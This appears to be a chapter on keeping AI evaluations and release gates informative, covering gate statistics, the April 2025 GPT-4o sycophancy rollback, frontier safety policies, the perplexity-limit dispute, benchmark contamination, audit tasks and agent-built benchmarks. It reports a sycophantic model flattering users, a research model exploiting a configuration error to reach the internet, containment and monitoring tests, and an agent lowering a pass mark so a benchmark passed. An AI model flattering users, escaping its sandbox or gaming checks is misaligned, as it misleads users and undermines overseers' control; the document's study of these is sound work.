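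The team also has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. It can block a release only if the test establishes a decline, or allow a release only if the test rules out a decline larger than the margin (a non-inferiority test). On FinanceBench, the TREC-Biogen model's score fell by 4.4 points, with a 90% confidence interval from a loss of 10.5 points to a gain of 1.7. The model would pass under the first policy and fail under the second with a margin of five points, so a team that chose the policy after seeing these numbers would be choosing whether the model passes.

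The non-inferiority test needs enough questions for good agents to pass it. For a slice with scores near p, the number is:

n = (1.645 + z)² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

Here 1.645 limits the chance of passing an agent that is worse by the full margin to 5%, and z depends on how often an equally good agent should pass. It is 0.84 for an 80% chance on one slice. For an 80% chance of passing on six slices at once, each slice needs a 96% chance, which makes z 1.79. At scores near 75%, this gives:

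| Margin | Questions for one slice | Questions per slice for a six-slice gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 120 | 220 |
| 5 points | 460 | 890 |
| 3 points | 1,290 | 2,460 |
| 2 points | 2,900 | 5,540 |

The 5% limit doesn't need to be tighter when there are six slices, because a bad agent still has to pass the slice where it is bad. The extra slices only make the gate harder for good agents to pass. FinanceBench's 150 questions are enough for a ten-point margin on that slice alone, but not for a much stricter one.

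Repeated tests weaken a gate unless the team counts every result. If a company requires 80% on 150 questions and the agent's true score is 78%, the agent will pass 31% of the time. If the team can retest on new questions after a failure, the chance of passing rises to 53% with two attempts and 67% with three. A fairer rule is to ask another 150 questions whenever the first score is between 75% and 85%, and to judge the agent on all 300 answers. Under this rule, the agent passes about 22% of the time.

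### When the gate becomes the target

Developers can see from a failed check exactly which slice to work on. If they train on that slice and then rerun the same tasks, the gate has become a training target, and the second score is not the same kind of evidence as the first.

The TREC-Biogen model needed about four more correct answers on FinanceBench and one or two on BrowseComp-Plus to meet the two-point margin. Writing instructions for just those five or six questions may take very little work, and it would get the model through the gate without helping customers who ask anything else.

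Even a retest on new questions can mislead, because a slice that fails is more likely than usual to have scored low by chance. When an agent that is actually no worse fails the 5% check on FinanceBench, its measured fall averages 7.6 points. On new questions that fall would disappear on average, even if the team had left the agent unchanged. To find out whether the training helped, the team should also run the version from before the training on the new questions.

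The training may have lowered other scores, so the developers have to run the whole suite again. The repaired slice should count as a target slice from then on. If someone keeps a set of tasks hidden from the developers, repeating the test on those tasks removes the benefit of fixing individual questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after the update had passed the company's tests. The update was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

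OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update. Results generally looked good on tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. No release test measured it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

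OpenAI released the update despite vague misgivings because the numbers were good. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because the results OpenAI examined included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had also added a training reward based on those ratings. A model trained to please users will tend to score well on such a test, even if it has become more sycophantic. OpenAI now believes that the added reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

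None of the numerical rules would have stopped this release, because no slice measured sycophancy. Only human review could have stopped it, and OpenAI overruled the reviewers. That decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell from this case how many good releases such doubts would block.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the A/B results are good and the evidence of a problem comes from indirect measurements or testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests and planned an early trial phase for volunteers.

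### When a low score permits release

A company wants a high score on a test of usefulness, but a low score on a test of dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-protected computers, lets it release a model without extra precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

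These gates reverse the usual incentive to score high. A developer in a hurry has a reason to test the model in a basic harness with a short time limit, and either choice can lower the score by many points. On Terminal-Bench, scores differed by 20 to 30 points between harnesses. For this reason, the policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation organisation METR, share an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what a model can do. The strongest harness and the largest realistic budget are the right choices for these tests.

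Attack tests also need different statistics, because an attacker may need only one success, whereas a customer needs the agent to succeed every time. If each attempt works 2% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. Even if 20 attacks in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence takes about 300 failed attacks in a row.

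A release gate for dangerous capabilities should not use an average score. If a model knows little biology but can break into a power company's network, the low biology score could bring the average down enough to hide the danger. Each danger needs its own limit, and exceeding any limit should trigger the safeguards.

### How developers decide in practice

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the process into research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

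During research, OpenAI keeps models away from the live internet and has teams of its own models try to break out. Before employees can use a model more widely, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitoring systems detect when it doesn't. Before a public release, it runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from employees' use. Reviewing these alerts can reveal behaviour that no prepared test covers, much as the GPT-4o testers did.

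According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has postponed some releases, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself more time to meet its safety standards. It also paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

A model can score high for danger without OpenAI abandoning it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI rates each danger separately. EconoTimes lists the later GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical risks.

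It is harder to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough than to check whether a score exceeds a threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any leading model continues with reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to apply as rigorously to AI. A written argument can include evidence that no score captures, but it also leaves more room for judgement by a company that wants to sell the model.

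Outside assessors can reduce this conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols for these assessments cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight of its leading models' scores on its own capability index to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI development. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above it, within the margin of error, while Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The check can detect acceleration, but like a regression margin that moves with every release, it misses steady change, however large the total. A model could score 27 points higher than its predecessor of two years earlier and still be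 on the line.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how to measure capability for an industry-wide gate that would limit how capable the leading models may become.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The formulas are:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to each actual next token)

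perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone.

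Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the broader case in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass people, and argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve.

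Perplexity has an advantage over a suite of tasks because models do not saturate it as they do benchmarks. But it is measured before reinforcement learning, and Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this misses much of what makes models capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which a limit on perplexity would have treated alike because they had roughly the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 127 and 149, which correspond to expected scores of 2% and 68% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI.

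Kaplan expects the limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Developers shift their effort in the same way when a suite measures only some of the work.

Comparing companies' models is difficult too, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve that problem, but each company also tests on its own private data. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve with a warning that only its shape, not its height,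 can be compared with OpenAI's (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

A company could also make its model look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". This model would be very bad at predicting words containing a "Z". If those words made up one token in a thousand, and the model gave each a probability of e^−100, its average loss would rise by 0.1, but it would be almost as capable.

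Pachocki concedes several of these problems, including that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and ignores progress outside pretraining. Supporters argue that the alternatives are worse or vaguer. Larsen and colleagues consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is a definite number. They think a perplexity limit would help somewhat, though less than other ways of slowing development, and would use it alongside other measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, estimates that perplexity misses at least half the picture, because OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He still wants every laboratory to publish its figures, so that outsiders can at least see how fast each company's own models are improving.

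## Keeping a suite informative once people optimise against it

Once a suite decides releases, purchases or training rewards, developers have reasons to raise its scores by any available means. Each defence works against some of those means and not others:

| What raises the score | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model has seen the questions | New questions of the same type | Training that helps only with that type |
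| Training covers only some kinds of work | Task types that developers do not train on | Tuning against the reported scores |
| The team keeps adjusting the agent to the scores | A private test with few attempts | Errors that outsiders cannot find |
| Any of these, by an unknown amount | Audit tasks beside the familiar ones | Inflation too small to tell from chance |

### How different the held-out tasks should be

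In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argue that the more general the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the more its held-out part should differ from what developers work with. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality. The third column gives examples of these levels for an agent that reads company filings.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | What to hold out | Example | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
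|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of question | Questions of the same kind | Another company's operating income | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Questions under new conditions | Filings with a new page layout | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in a domain | Tasks | Comparing lease costs across ten filings | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in many domains | Domains | Processing a refund | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 had a suitable holdout, even though the researchers counted stated plans to add one. Seven had neither a holdout nor a stated plan. The researchers often had to guess the intended level because the builders had not stated it.

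WebArena tests agents on copies of six websites. An agent called STeP once led its leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent, but STeP's developers had written procedures for particular WebArena tasks. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This fails if the site changes its addresses, and it doesn't help on other sites. The design was reasonable because the developers had set out to handle tasks known in advance, but a company choosing a web agent from the leaderboard would have been misled. Testing on a seventh site would have exposed the problem, but new questions about the same six might not have.

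*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using different environments as well as different tasks for training and testing, ideally with different websites, task types and difficulty levels.

KARLBench has holdouts at two of the four levels. For its two target slices, Databricks trained on different questions about the same documents. The other four slices are whole tasks held out of training, which is the right level for testing a claim about document search in general. But a slice is no longer held out once people use its scores to make decisions, so if Databricks picks its next model by the scores on those four slices, they become target slices too.

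### What a filter for copies can miss

New questions are a good test only if the training questions do not repeat them. *KARL* describes how Databricks checked the medical questions that its model had generated for training. Databricks first deleted exact copies of the 65 evaluation questions. It then used an embedding model to find the twenty generated questions most similar to each evaluation question, and deleted any that GPT-4o-mini judged to be paraphrases.

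The limit of twenty could matter because Databricks also gave the generator the evaluation questions as examples, four at a time. If it picked them at random, each evaluation question would have been an example for about 390 of the 6,270 report questions generated in the mixed model's first round. If the generator produced more than twenty paraphrases of one evaluation question, some could have stayed in the training set.

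A paraphrase check also misses different questions with overlapping answers. For example, a good report on what evidence supports mRNA vaccines against new variants would contain many of the same facts as one on why health agencies recommended updated boosters. Comparing the nuggets and supporting documents as well as the questions would catch more of these overlaps.

Filtering Databricks' own training questions also cannot affect the data GLM 4.5 Air was trained on before Databricks obtained it. Five of the six slices come from public tests, so that earlier data may include some of their questions.

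### Reporting the score without the target slices

A reader can remove the target slices from a macro-average of n slices with a short calculation:

score without target slices = (n × total − sum of target slice scores) ÷ (n − number of target slices)

For Databricks' mixed model, this gives (6 × 58.9 − 80.2 − 58.5) ÷ 4, or 53.7. A fair comparison drops the same slices for every agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 58.6 on the full suite and 55.4 without those two slices. The mixed model leads by 0.3 points on the full suite but trails by 1.7 on the four slices it did not train on, so its lead depends entirely on the two it did train on. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

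The calculation is possible because Databricks disclosed what it trained on. If another company had trained its model on questions like those in FinanceBench and kept quiet, that slice would still count in its favour, and Databricks would look worse for having been open. A suite's rules could require every developer to state, for each slice:

- whether it trained on the questions, on similar or generated ones, or on the same documents
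- whether it used the scores to choose prompts, settings or checkpoints.

If a developer does not answer when asked whether it optimised against a slice, readers should treat that slice as a possible target. For many commercial models, this would leave readers with no slice to rely on, which is a strong reason to have private tests as well.

### Leaks that developers do not intend

A developer can also be wrong about what its agent has seen. In December 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard withdrew results from an airline harness whose prompt contained test tasks, according to *TAU-bench Airline*. A search of the model's training data could have missed this leak, because the model might never have trained on those tasks.

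Agents with web access can find leaked answers during the test. Anthropic screened Claude Opus 4.6's runs on BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts from the web, for unintended solutions. An improved screen flagged 11 in the multi-agent runs. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still answered eight correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it nearly four times as much, so rerunning the questions is fairer than assuming the agents needed the leaks. The effect was small in this case, but Anthropic's earlier screening had missed some of the leaks.

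Keeping tasks private keeps their answers off the web and stops developers from fixing a model's failures on individual questions. This slows tuning to the suite but doesn't prevent it, because developers can still learn from each reported score. Maintainers might therefore limit the number of attempts or use a method such as the reusable holdout. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer could also record the questions during testing, so maintainers need either an enforceable promise that it won't or new questions for the next test.

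### Audit tasks

Holding tasks back does not measure how inflated an existing score already is. Education researchers usually estimate this from a second test with no consequences. But such tests are often unavailable, use a different scale, or matter so little to pupils that they try less hard. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) therefore proposes placing audit questions inside the main test.

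An audit question covers something the test is supposed to measure but avoids a pattern that teachers could have prepared pupils for. For example, one guide to a Massachusetts exam advised pupils to memorise triangles with sides in the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras's theorem generally have whole-number answers. A "style" audit question would use a triangle that fits neither ratio, so pupils would have to apply the theorem. A "content" audit question would cover a relevant topic that the test usually omits.

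Suppose every ordinary question in a finance slice asks for a change between two consecutive years. A style audit task could ask for the change over three years, and a content audit task could ask about lease costs. An agent that does well on three-year changes but badly on leases has learned a real but narrow skill. If it also fails on three-year changes, it has probably learned the question format instead of the calculation.

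Audit tasks may simply be harder than ordinary ones. To allow for this, the builder can compare the tuned agent with one that nobody tuned for the suite:

estimated inflation = tuned agent's gap between ordinary and audit tasks − untuned agent's gap

If the tuned agent scores 84 on ordinary tasks and 68 on audit tasks, its gap is 16 points. If an untuned agent scores 74 and 66, about 8 of those points reflect the audit tasks being harder, and the other 8 are the estimated inflation. With 150 ordinary tasks and 50 audit tasks, this estimate would have a standard error of about 7 points even if both agents answered the same questions, so an audit slice of that size can reveal only severe inflation.

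*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the first trials of audit questions in schools. The trials used New York State's mathematics tests, where scores had risen far faster than on the national test, and nearly seven times as much in grade eight. The researchers could not interpret the raw gap between ordinary and audit questions, so they checked whether it was larger for pupils who had just missed the "proficient" mark the year before, whom teachers had the strongest reason to coach. The audit questions worked as expected in many of the trials, but a number found no effect. In two of the three studies, each pupil answered only a few audit questions. Agents can answer hundreds, so the method may work better for them, provided the builder replaces audit tasks once developers have seen them.

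### How benchmarks end

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a set of 500 programming tasks that engineers had screened for faults. By February 2026 it had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious faults in 59.4%:

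- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task did not mention. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for features that the task did not ask for.
- Another 5.1% had other problems.

Together, these percentages represent about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the best score was already close to the limit for an agent working only from the instructions.

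Models sometimes passed faulty tasks anyway, apparently because they had memorised them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included the software version that introduced a parameter the tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three leading models for memorisation of every task, and all three could reproduce original fixes or exact wording for some of them. Gemini 3 Flash could do so from only a task's ID. OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorisation had added to the scores.

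Epoch AI kept the benchmark on its website with a warning. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* described its 731 public tasks in four programming languages and announced that the center would use it on its dashboard. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported another audit, in which software engineers judged 249 of the tasks (34.1%) broken and a human-supervised automated pipeline found 200 (27.4%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

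A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 sound, so at least 105 of its passes were on tasks they judged broken. Some of those tasks had tests lax enough to accept incomplete work. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the instructions left out.

OpenAI named no successor but asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, because changes taken from public projects often come with incomplete descriptions and overly strict tests. Newer candidates include *SWE-Bench ProMax*, which tests large-scale restructuring of code in several languages.

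Benchmarks can also end because models solve them. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that Epoch AI had declared the benchmark saturated. Others continue in refined form, as the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam does in HLE-Diamond.

### Generating new tasks automatically

Writing replacement tasks by hand takes a lot of specialists' time, so researchers have tried giving the work to agents. Meta's Benchmark Factory repairs a benchmark until it ranks models of known strength in the expected order. It draws its tasks from Meta's private code, so models from outside the company are unlikely to have seen the solutions.

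Such a benchmark could fit only the models used to build it, so Shahidi and colleagues tested five finished benchmarks, built with Claude models, on configurations that had played no part in the construction. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of tasks and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort. In nine of the ten comparisons within single benchmarks, the newer model or higher effort setting scored higher, as expected.

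A suite can rank models correctly and still contain poor tasks. Three engineers reviewed a sample of 30 tasks, one engineer per task, and rated six as poor. They also judged five of 58 grading decisions wrong. In all five, the grader failed an agent for leaving out details that the task never gave, much like the faults in SWE-bench. Such faults can lower every model's score alike, so comparing models does not reveal them.

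The agent that builds the benchmarks can also mistake a technical fault for low ability. During development, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because its model name was invalid, and the building agent responded by lowering the pass mark from 80 to 60. The resulting benchmark was accepted, but the researchers later withdrew it. The system now has to check that the runs worked before it interprets their scores.

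In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a cheap substitute for SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each agent had 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a grader, with the goal of ranking seven known models in the same order as the original benchmark. The researchers then added three models that the agent had not seen. Across ten attempts, the substitutes correctly ordered an average of 56% of the pairs of known models, but only 51% of the pairs that included a new one. Guessing would get about half right.

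In the worst case, a substitute for SWE-bench Verified correctly ordered 70% of the known pairs of models but 14% of the pairs that included a new model. The best substitute, built by Claude Opus 4.7 for Terminal-Bench, correctly ordered 75% of the pairs that included a new model. Each result is imprecise because there were only three new models, but Zhu and colleagues reasonably conclude that these benchmarks are far from reliable substitutes.

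A builder rewarded for difficulty may write tasks that are impossible or that exploit a quirk of the models it can test. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) guard against both in their system, AutoBenchmark. The builder has to supply a solution that scores at least 90%, a language model checks each version for validity and feasibility, and outside models attempt the tasks without the builder seeing their results.

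Left to itself, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98%. With a one-sentence instruction from a person, it built a test of whether the authors of a paper have answered a reviewer's criticism. Claude Opus 5 scored about 15 points lower on this test, but Nemotron 3.5 scored about the same as before. Detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources made the test much harder for every model in the table:

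| Model | Part of the building loop? | No instruction | One-sentence instruction | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Yes | 90 | 84.4 | 43.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | No | 80 | 81 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 98 | 83.1 | 65.9 |

Compared with the one-sentence instruction, the detailed instructions lowered Nemotron's and Muse Spark's scores by about the same amount, but lowered Claude Opus 5's by less than half as much. Part of the added difficulty may therefore have been specific to weaker models. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, so small differences mean little.

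The quality checks also found faults that the scores could not reveal. In one version, the supporting files contained the answers, which made the tasks look easy. In another, the builder had achieved its lowest score so far with tasks that failed the feasibility check. But Muse Spark built the tasks, graded the answers and ran the quality checks, so Li and colleagues' evidence would be stronger if people or another company's model had checked the final tasks.

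For now, agents are more useful for producing candidate tasks than for deciding what a suite should test. A builder who generates tasks with agents should try them on models from several companies and have specialists review a sample. The builder should also run several agents on both the old and new tasks, so that readers can tell whether a lower score reflects a harder test or a weaker agent. These agents should not have been tuned on the old tasks, because their old scores will then be inflated and the new tasks will look harder than they are.

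### The costs of secrecy

Private tasks stay useful for longer, but fewer people can find their faults. OpenAI did not build SWE-bench Pro, but it could audit the benchmark's public part because it had the tasks and tests. Nobody outside Meta can do the same for Benchmark Factory's benchmarks, which contain internal code, and only Databricks can check PMBench's answer key for mistakes.

Readers also have to trust whoever runs a private suite. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises companies for announcing models with scores on their own internal tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one such test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe the tasks or give results for other companies' models. A company that runs the test and builds the model could tune on the tasks or drop the ones its model fails without outsiders knowing. PMBench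 has this weakness too, because keeping it secret stops rivals from training on it but doesn't stop Databricks.

Ganhotra argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail", and would apply the same rule to internal tests. The trail would include the results of human review, any hidden requirements, the checks for leaks, and a separate score for any cleaner subset of the benchmark. OpenAI's audits do not meet this standard. The company published its findings but did not say which tasks it considered broken, so other developers cannot exclude those tasks and recalculate their scores.

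A keeper can provide some of this evidence without revealing the current tasks to developers, by publishing tasks as it retires them and letting an independent group inspect the ones still in use. Handing the test to an outside organisation removes the conflict of interest, but a developer whose agent fails a private task cannot see whether the agent or the grader was wrong. The keeper therefore needs a way for a third party to examine the task and settle the dispute.
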